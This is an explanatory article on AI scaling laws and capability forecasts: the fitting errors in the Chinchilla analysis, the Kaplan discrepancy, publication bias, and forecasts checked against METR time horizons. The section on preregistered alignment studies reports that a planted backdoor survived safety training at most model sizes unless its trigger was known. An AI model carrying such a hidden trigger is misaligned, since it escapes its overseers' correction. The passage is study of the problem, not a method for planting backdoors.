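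Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR mostly times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's September analysis used estimated times, so a task rated at two hours in one dataset may be rated differently in the other.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is slower, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Selection could flatten this trend too. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the company says they are delegating longer and higher-level work as the year goes on. Suppose agents improve from 50% to 70% on the usual two-hour tasks, and researchers also start delegating an equal number of harder two-hour tasks, on which agents succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate stays at 50%, even though the agents have improved. OpenAI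 could check for this by giving each new model the same sample of real tasks from January.

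## Errors and missing results in published scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that links a model's loss or score to its size, training data or computing power. Developers train many small models, fit the formula to the results, and use it to decide how large the next expensive model should be. Because one team controls the experiments, a scaling law avoids some of the selection in charts of released models. But the team still chooses the runs, the formula and the fitting program, and decides whether to publish.

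### The formula and its floor

The best-known scaling law has the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or 14%. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.

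E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters divides the model term by 2^0.35, or about 1.27.

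Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) proposed this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted it by searching for the five values that minimize the total penalty for prediction errors across all their training runs. Each error is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. The penalty, a Huber function, grows with the square of the error up to a threshold of about 0.1% and in proportion to the error after that. The penalty for a 1% error is 19 times that for a 0.1% error, instead of the 100 times that squaring would give, so a few strange runs can't dominate the fit. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, they started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result.

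The floor matters because a power law is a straight line on a log-log chart only after someone subtracts the right floor. In this invented example, the true floor is 1:

| N | Loss | Loss above a floor of 1 | Loss above a floor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With the true floor, each hundredfold increase in N cuts the remaining loss tenfold, so the exponent is 0.5 throughout. With a floor of 0.9, the exponent is 0.37 over the first step and 0.13 over the second, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that scaling was rapidly becoming less effective. With a floor of 1.005, the exponents are 0.51 and then 0.64, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that scaling was becoming more effective.

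Analysts rarely know the floor, so they fit it along with the other parameters, which tends to produce the floor that makes the line straightest. With three evenly spaced points like these, some floor makes the line perfectly straight whenever the second drop in loss is smaller than the first, so the straightness is no evidence for a power law.

A small error in one loss can also shift the estimated floor by a large amount relative to the remaining possible improvement. If the last model's loss came out as 1.02 instead of 1.01, the best-fitting floor would be about 1.012. A loss of 1.005 would then look impossible at any size, although a model four times as large as the last one would reach it.

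### The Chinchilla fit and its correction

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find out how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Training a model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less data.

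The formula gives the best division. The loss is lowest when making the model slightly larger would save exactly as much loss as the sacrificed data would add, which happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

Replacing D with C/(6N) shows that N^(a+b) must grow in proportion to C^b. The best model size therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)).

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated this exponent in two ways that don't use the formula. They compared training curves to find which run reached each loss with the least compute, and they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute to find the size with the lowest loss. These methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49, compared with 0.46 from the formula. The researchers concluded that model size and data should grow about equally fast.

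DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while Gopher scored 60.0%. So two other methods and a large test run supported the main recommendation.

The fitted formula was less sound. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the data from a figure in the paper. Each point's position gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss, to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, left out five with unusually high losses, and refitted the formula to the other 240. The last three rows of this table follow from the fitted values:

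| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for the best model size, b/(a+b) | 0.457 | 0.513 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Growth in best size with 1,000 times the compute | 23-fold | 35-fold |

(The exponents in the original fit give 0.457, though Besiroglu's table lists 0.454.)

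The corrected formula is consistent with the other two methods and with the size DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. The original formula overestimated how much limited data raises a model's loss. For Chinchilla, the increase was 0.14 under the original formula and 0.08 under the corrected one. The original formula's optimal models were therefore smaller and trained on more data, with about 70 tokens per parameter instead of about 20.

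The main cause was a mistake in the fitting program. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the original team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change which values fit best, but it makes each improvement in the fit several hundred times smaller. The program was set to stop once improvements became tiny, so it stopped too early.

Rounding made the published formula less accurate. The paper printed b as 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a training set of 100 billion tokens, that difference makes the data term about 13% too large. Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit that Besiroglu's team first noticed, but the unrounded values still fit significantly worse than the new ones.

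The same early stopping made the results look far too certain. To estimate uncertainty, Hoffmann's team refitted the formula to 100 random subsets of the data. The program stopped near its starting point each time, so the estimates hardly varied. The 80% interval for the exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes the 0.457 implied by the team's unrounded values. Besiroglu's interval is about 50 times as wide. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 2,500 times as many runs, or roughly 600,000. The original team probably did fewer than 500.

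The refit's exact numbers are also uncertain. When Besiroglu's team put the five excluded runs back, b rose from 0.37 to 0.45. They still list the exponent for model size as 0.512 with those runs included, but their values of a and b imply 0.57, or a model 50 times larger for 1,000 times the compute. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, also reports errors in how the team extracted the data from the figure.

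Choosing a somewhat wrong model size raises the loss only slightly. According to the refit, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's budget would have a loss 0.003 higher than the best possible model. About 13% more compute would make up the difference. At 1,000 times that budget, a model sized by the original formula would need about 40% more compute to make up the difference. The exponent is so hard to estimate because models of quite different sizes have almost the same loss. The difference of 0.003 is smaller than the error in reading losses from the figure.

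### Fits that agree on the data and disagree later

A scaling law's predictions can remain uncertain even when the fitting program runs to completion. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same formula to each of four sets of training runs, including the rebuilt Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. They used the standard method, starting from 3,125 combinations of values, then looked for other values that fitted the data at least as well. They compared the predictions at up to 300 times the largest training budget. The highest and lowest predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

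Some of that spread comes from poor searching. A fit that is far from the best possible one has many equally good alternatives. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound to measure how far ordinary fits are from the best one. They divide the possible parameter values into boxes and calculate the lowest error that any values in a box could have. If that error is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, they discard the box. Otherwise they split it and repeat. This eventually produces a fit that is provably close to the best. Compared with that fit, the ordinary fits had errors 2% to 180% higher.

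Starting the search from more points doesn't reliably improve the fit. On the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than a grid of 3,125 because the smaller grid happened to include a better starting point.

The ambiguity can remain even when the search for the best fit works well. In an invented dataset, two laws with errors within 1% of the minimum gave estimates of the compute needed for a distant target that differed 75-fold. That gap is between the most extreme fits, so two reasonable analysts would usually disagree by less. Even so, a single fitted curve can hide most of the uncertainty, as it did with METR's time horizons.

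### Why Kaplan's exponent was higher

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. At that rate, 1,000 times the compute requires a model 155 times as large. With an exponent of 0.5, the model should be only 32 times as large. Developers followed Kaplan's scaling law for about two years, until Chinchilla, and built models that were too large for their training data.

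Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's method with models of up to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of it at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent moved like this:

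| Setup | Exponent | R-squared of the line | Growth in best size with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.999 | 320-fold |
| Counting the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 | 131-fold |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 | 64-fold |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 52-fold |
| Tuning other settings for each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.497 | 0.997 | 31-fold |

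Hoffmann's explanation accounts for only the small step from 0.602 to 0.571. The last setup reached the Chinchilla exponent without lowering the learning rate.

The other three corrections matter because the errors affected small models most. Kaplan's team didn't count the last layer, which turns a model's calculations into a prediction of the next token. This understated the size of the largest models by about 10% and the smallest by about 90%. If a model's size and compute are both understated tenfold, its point on a logarithmic chart of size against compute moves one step, or a factor of ten, down and one step left. On a line with a slope of 0.5, a point one step to the left should be only half a step lower, so the small models' points fall too low and the fitted line becomes steeper.

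During warmup, the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire best training run for some small models. Those models needed extra data to get through it, so the best model for a small amount of compute looked smaller than it should have. Each step also processed too many tokens for small models, which then trained for only a few hundred steps. Kaplan's team had noticed the second problem, and correcting for it had already reduced their estimate from 0.88 to 0.73.

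Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found much of the explanation for the difference between the two laws without training large models. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and used it to generate results for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. They then left the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, out of the model sizes, as Kaplan had done. With the original Chinchilla values, the estimated exponent relating best model size to compute was 0.74, although the formula behind the data had an exponent of 0.46. With Besiroglu's values, the estimate was 0.78 instead of 0.51. The relationship between best size and compute was no longer a true power law, but it looked like one over Kaplan's range.

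The two teams give different weight to how parameters are counted. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause, together with the small scale of Kaplan's models. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer accounts for slightly more than a third of the total change. The teams disagree partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted figure of 0.73, while Porian's team started from the unadjusted method.

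Every fitted line in the table has an R-squared of at least 0.993, including the one with the least accurate exponent. A close fit to a straight line therefore doesn't show that the slope is right.

Kaplan's team also left out the floor when they related loss to compute, and found that loss falls as C^−0.057. In Besiroglu's version of the Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178. Despite this difference, when Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to data generated from the Chinchilla one, they got an exponent of −0.069 or −0.066, not far from Kaplan's −0.057.

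Leaving out the floor matters much more for extrapolation. The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97. With 1,000 times the compute, that loss would fall to 1.33 at Kaplan's rate, but only to 1.86 with the floor. Both formulas can fit small models well, but the one without a floor predicts losses below the other's floor.

Later work has mostly supported Chinchilla's advice that model size and training data should grow about equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the method and results under various changes and confirmed this advice. The advice is much better established than the formula's loss predictions for models far larger than any used to fit it.

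### What scaling papers report

Researchers found the Chinchilla mistakes because the paper included a detailed figure and described its fitting method. Many papers give readers less to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law, usually a power law. Forty of the 51 papers described how they trained the models, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Nineteen shared their analysis code, and 17 provided the models' scores or saved copies of the models. So about two-thirds of the papers didn't provide the results a reader would need to refit the curve independently.

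The samples were often small too. Papers that stated how many data points they used for each law had between four and several hundred, and most had fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Most papers didn't report a meaningful check of whether the law was valid.

Li and colleagues then fitted many laws themselves, using the rebuilt Chinchilla data, Porian's runs and new models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one decision at a time and compared the recommended model sizes. Every decision they tried had some effect, and several could produce a law that agreed with what the analyst already believed.

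The range of runs used to fit the scaling law affected the estimated best ratio of training tokens to parameters. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a ratio below 18 for large budgets, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave a ratio above 22. A team that expects the best ratio to be near 20 and trains only models near that ratio could easily get the result it expects.

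The starting point of the search can have a similar effect. Li's team got almost exactly the published Chinchilla law from the rebuilt data when they started from the published values, but searching from the full grid gave a better fit with different values. Researchers who start from a famous result may therefore think they have replicated it when their program has only stayed close to where it began.

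Other choices had less predictable effects. Using one learning rate for every model, instead of finding the best rate for each, changed the law greatly. Including results from partway through training often brought the fit closer to Chinchilla's, but not reliably. Changing the penalty for errors in the fit mattered less than most of the other decisions.

These refits show that researchers can easily reach different conclusions from similar runs, but not that anyone chose an analysis because it gave an attractive answer. The Chinchilla error, for instance, made the formula disagree with the paper's other two methods, while a team looking for a neat result would have wanted all three to agree.

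### Is there publication bias?

Publication bias occurs when the outcome of a study affects whether researchers publish it. In scaling research, teams might publish straight-line scaling laws and abandon tasks on which larger models improved erratically. Surveys of published papers can't measure how often this happens, because they don't include the abandoned work. Li and colleagues, for example, measured only the details missing from published papers.

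The best evidence here about bias in machine-learning results comes from medicine. In *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) studied programs meant to distinguish people with brain disorders from healthy people. Among published studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, those with more participants reported lower accuracy, even though more data should improve accuracy, or at least not reduce it.

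Selective publication can make accuracy seem to fall as studies grow, even when true accuracy stays the same, because small studies give noisier results. For example, if every program is really 75% accurate, researchers publish only results above 80%, and small studies have a standard error of 10 points, then 31% of small studies are published, with an average reported accuracy of 86%. Studies with 16 times as many people have a standard error of 2.5 points, so only 2% are published, with an average of 81%.

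Saidi and colleagues built a model of this process. It assumes that accuracy follows a power law in sample size, adds noise and an allowance for overfitting (tuning a program too closely to its data), and removes results below an unknown threshold. In simulations where they knew the true curve, the model could recover it from the published results alone. They then applied it to real studies and compared its estimated limits on accuracy with large studies that came out later:

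| Condition, from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later large study |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% |

Two of the three later results are inside their intervals. The autism result is below its interval. The correction may have been too small in that case, or the later study may have been harder for other reasons.

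Even in this case, the researchers inferred publication bias from the shape of the published results, without a list of unpublished studies. In their model, part of the excess accuracy comes from overfitting, which can happen even if researchers publish everything. Large studies might also include more varied patients, which would lower their accuracy without any publication bias. The inference seems reasonable for brain disorders, but it doesn't show how common publication bias is in research on scaling laws.

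For scaling laws that predict loss, there is less need to suspect that failed results went unpublished. Porian's team reported results for both their faulty and corrected setups, and all of them were very close to straight lines. Loss seems to change smoothly with scale even when the experiment contains mistakes. Selective publication could still affect which exponents or loss floors people report, but it isn't needed to explain why the lines are smooth.

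Performance on particular tasks is much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. If a team with results like these published only the smooth cases, readers would never learn that most of the tasks didn't scale predictably. The finding shows how much selective reporting could hide, but not how much researchers have hidden. Measuring that would require comparing the tasks that teams tested with those they published.

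### Preregistered measurements

Researchers can limit selective reporting by preregistering their studies, which means writing down their question, data and analysis before seeing the results. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Canale preregistered two studies of the effort needed to make models behave safely, rather than of the models' loss. For each kind of risk, Canale estimates an exponent for how quickly this effort grows with model size. An exponent below 1 means that the effort grows more slowly than model size.

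The first study reanalysed public data on text classifiers trained to resist attacks. The compute this training needed to bring the attackers' success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is model size and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much compute.

The second study tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05), while the effort to correct risky stated attitudes grew with an exponent of 0.48. The estimated exponent for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was 0.89, but the result was classed as undetermined under the preregistered rules. So was the result for a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Researchers could remove the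 backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples if they knew the trigger, but otherwise it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes.

A less careful researcher might have counted 0.89 as a third exponent below 1. Publishing the undetermined results lets readers see how many of the planned measurements gave a clear answer. But preregistration doesn't remove the other sources of error. The first study used data that were already public, and both studies followed reduced versions of Canale's full protocol. Canale repeated the two clear results on a second family of models, but one of those repetitions depends on the smallest model.

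Canale also proves that fits to small models can mislead when a total combines several power laws. Let

F(N) = a₁N^p₁ + a₂N^p₂ + …,

where all the multipliers a₁, a₂ and so on are positive. On a log-log chart, the slope of F at any size is the average of the exponents p₁, p₂ and so on, weighted by how much each term contributes to the total. As N grows, the terms with larger exponents make up more of the total, so the average rises. (The slope changes at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which can't be negative.) A straight line fitted to small models will therefore always predict too low a total for larger ones, unless all the exponents are equal.

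For example, let F = 100√N + N:

| N | First term | Second term | Slope at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.95 |

A power law fitted to the first two rows has an exponent of 0.52 and predicts a total of about 130,000 at N = 1,000,000, but the true total is 1.1 million. The prediction is too low because the term that dominates at large N adds very little to the totals for the small models.

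The same mathematics explains the effect of leaving out the floor, as Kaplan's team did. The floor is constant, so it is a power law with an exponent of 0, while the rest of the loss has a negative exponent. As models grow, the rest shrinks, the floor makes up more of the total, and the slope rises towards 0. A power law fitted to small models therefore predicts losses that are too low for large ones.

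The proof holds only if every term is a positive power law that continues forever. If some kinds of failure level off or disappear in larger models, a fit to small models can overestimate the growth instead. The slope may have been changing in Canale's models, because the local exponents for false answers and risky attitudes rose towards 1 at the larger sizes. The overall figures of −0.05 and 0.48 may therefore be poor guides to models beyond the tested range.

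### How to check a scaling law

The most useful check is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and see how well the law predicts them. An even stronger check is to record the prediction before the larger model finishes training, as OpenAI did for some of GPT-4's results. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on held-out runs that used up to 1,024 times as much compute as the runs in the fit. The average penalty was more than 11 times as large on the held-out runs, and typical errors in predicted loss rose from about 0.9% to 9% or more. For a model with a loss near 2, a 9% error is 0.18, which is more than the remaining gap between Chinchilla's loss and the refitted floor.

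That paper proposes a rival formula, which could bias its comparison against the Chinchilla formula. However, it reports using the data and fitting method that gave the Chinchilla formula its best performance.

Analysts should also check the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted losses. If the formula has the right shape, the residuals should scatter around zero at every size. A pattern in them means that something is wrong, even when R-squared is high. For example, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the invented losses 2.0, 1.1 and 1.01 is 8% too low at both ends and 19% too high in the middle, because it leaves out the floor that the losses approach. In the Chinchilla case, plotting the rounded formula's residuals made the problem obvious, because they weren't centred on zero.

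Analysts should plot the residuals against data and compute as well as model size. The five runs that Besiroglu's team excluded all had very little data for their size, at less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. An analyst can drop such runs if the law isn't meant to cover them, but should show the fit with and without them.

Comparing formulas helps show how much a forecast depends on the chosen shape. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which model size and data interact. On one full set of training runs, both had an R-squared above 0.99, but the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large when predicting models larger than those used in the fit. On the most distant runs, the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.46 and 2.32. When the formulas were fitted to a smaller selection of runs, those errors were 9.82 and 1.57.

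Which formula does better depends on the test. When *Skaling* applied the same further adjustment to both formulas on the full set, the Chinchilla formula did better on the most distant runs, with an error of 0.79 against 1.55. An analyst could make either formula look better by reporting only one of these tests. Reporting every comparison is safer, as is giving the range of forecasts when several formulas predict the held-out runs about equally well.

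These checks all require the data. A full run log would list the size, training data, settings and loss of every run, including failed ones, and the reason for leaving any out of the fit. It would also record the formulas the team tried, the starting values and stopping rule of the fitting program, and the unrounded fitted values. Such a log would have saved Besiroglu's team from having to estimate losses from the colours in a figure. If teams also logged the tasks they tested but didn't publish, researchers could start to measure publication bias directly.

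## Capability forecasts checked against later results

An analyst can make a curve fit past results by adding parameters until it passes through every point, or by trying several shapes and keeping the best. A prospective prediction is a harder test than a good fit because the forecaster fixes it, along with the rule for scoring it, before the results exist. For example, the sigmoid with a turning point in June 2025 fitted METR's time horizons well, but newer models soon passed its ceiling.

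Forecasts based on an artifact can also prove correct, as long as whatever causes the artifact continues. Suppose testers replace their main benchmark whenever the best model reaches 80%, and choose a new one on which it scores 20%. A forecaster who predicts another climb from 20% to 80% will keep being right, whether capability is speeding up or slowing down. If analysts plot only record-setting models, a forecast that the line won't fall is also certain to come true.

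A successful forecast is therefore evidence about the whole process that produces the chart, including the habits of the people who make the tests. To learn about the models alone, testers have to keep the tasks and testing procedure fixed. Costa (2026) similarly argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a score depends on the model, the benchmark version, the agent software, the computing budget and the scoring procedure, so a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system.

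### The 2021 contest

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, to be checked every 30 June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. These were the forecasts for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
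| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025.

The size of the MATH error depended on a single day, though. Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, a forecast of "no change" would have been almost exactly right and the contest's forecast would have been too high.

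*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the second year's results, including how Steinhardt's own forecast from July 2022 performed. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been 19 points too low, and a forecast that repeated the previous year's gain would have been 24 points too high. In July 2022, the median Hypermind forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so the median was only five points closer than a forecast of no change.

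The result also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that reported the 69.6% also reported a method that scored about ten points higher, but the contest excluded it because its developers had trained on data the rules didn't allow. Steinhardt acknowledges that two results aren't much to judge a forecaster by.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI had much more control over what it was predicting. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it predicted the model's final loss on a collection of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

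L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute and c is a floor. OpenAI fitted it to models trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and describes the prediction as highly accurate. The report doesn't give a numerical error or compare the formula with a rival.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. Here the formula was

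−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k),

with α and k positive. As an invented example, suppose small models have an average log pass rate of −2, equivalent to a typical pass rate of 14%, and that k is 0.1. A thousand times as much compute would then halve the 2 to 1, and the typical pass rate would rise to 37%.

This method only works on problems that the small models sometimes solve, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and very low pass rates take a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished. Its published graph shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

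This is good evidence that pass rates can rise smoothly on problems that small models already solve occasionally. But it can't show whether large models suddenly become able to solve problems that small ones never solve, because OpenAI had to leave those problems out. GPT-4 scored 67% on the full HumanEval set, against 48% for GPT-3.5, but OpenAI published no forecast for the full set.

The same report says that accuracy on a task called Hindsight Neglect had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong direction. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), because they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 35% gets the question right if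 the other three options have 25%, 20% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 40%. A forecaster would have to predict how all of these probabilities change with scale.

### Backtests and a year of agent benchmarks

Forecasters can test a method without waiting for new results by running a backtest, in which they hide the later part of an existing record and try to predict it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 models and six benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups, then predicted each group after the first using methods fitted to all the earlier groups. They scored the methods only on record-setting models.

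The simplest methods used an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. The others first predicted a general measure of capability, either a Chatbot Arena rating or a summary of several benchmarks, and then converted it into a score. Predicting the benchmark summary from release date worked best, with a root-mean-square error of 8.2 points. Predicting the Arena rating from release date gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting the score directly from release date gave 12.5. Predicting the Arena rating from compute worked worst, with an error of 19.7 points.

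These errors may make the methods look better than they are. Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods only with each other, so readers can't tell whether any of them beat a forecast of no change. Some test periods were only two months long. And a researcher who picks the best of six methods on a backtest benefits somewhat from luck, as a developer does when it publishes the best of several variants.

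Their real forecasts, for January 2026, are more informative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people:

| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
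| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change on all three benchmarks. The improvement was large on Cybench (an error of 16 points instead of 47) but small on SWE-bench Verified (6 points instead of 9) and RE-Bench (0.40 instead of 0.52). The survey was about as accurate as the trend on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much more accurate on RE-Bench.

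The errors went in different directions, and some may have come from the tests. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks capped SWE-bench Verified scores at about 80%, because the models it has run have together solved 87% of the tasks. The RE-Bench trend forecast used results from agents that METR hadn't tuned much, and the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they fitted their curves mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning models. That shift mattered, since Ho and colleagues found that every model to raise the overall capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

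The baseline can move while people are still forecasting. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and that OpenAI announced o3 in that period. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, which is impressive from a baseline of 2% but somewhat less so from 24%.

### METR's trend after March 2025

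In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. They said the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but their summary gave no rate for the acceleration, so only the seven-month doubling time is precise enough to test.

METR (2026) reports results on both its original and revised task suites for three models that later set records: o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each suite, the table extrapolates from that suite's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each model's release date. "Last year's rate" is a doubling about every 135 days, based on the record's rise from 8.5 to 56 minutes on the original suite in the year to February 2025. All figures in the table are in minutes.

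| Suite and model | Measured | No change | Doubling every seven months | Last year's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, o3 | 94 | 56 | 66 | 73 |
| Original, GPT-5 | 138 | 56 | 95 | 130 |
| Original, Opus 4.5 | 289 | 56 | 136 | 228 |
| Revised, o3 | 121 | 60 | 71 | 78 |
| Revised, GPT-5 | 214 | 60 | 102 | 140 |
| Revised, Opus 4.5 | 320 | 60 | 146 | 245 |

The seven-month trend was much more accurate than assuming no change, but its forecasts were too low every time. Its average error was 0.7 doublings on the original suite and 1.0 on the revised one. Forecasts using last year's rate were closer, with average errors of 0.3 and 0.5 doublings.

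Whether the seven-month trend failed depends on the task suite used to test it. Its forecasts for all three models are inside METR's confidence intervals on the original suite but just below them on the revised one. Because the models are the same, people could reasonably disagree about which suite should be used to judge a forecast made from the trend in March 2025.

Using the seven models with results on both suites, Costa estimated that one doubling on the original suite corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the revised one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. This conversion raises the seven-month forecast for Opus 4.5 from 146 minutes to 175, still far below the measured 320 minutes. The change of tasks therefore explains part of the forecast error, but most of it seems to come from faster progress, at least on this kind of task.

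The success of last year's rate should be treated with some caution, because the rate was easy to choose after the fact. Measuring from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 gives a doubling time of 110 days, and measuring from the release of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives 175 days. On the original suite, those rates predict 313 and 165 minutes for Opus 4.5. All three rates could be called "last year's rate", so a forecaster could claim credit only for one chosen in advance.

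The gap has since widened. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. By the start of October 2026, the seven-month doubling trend would have reached only about seven hours, and a doubling every 135 days would have reached about 20 hours. But METR had changed its tasks again by then, so this isn't a clean test of either rate.

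### A forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of roughly five hours. Doubling a little less than twice a year would give somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up.

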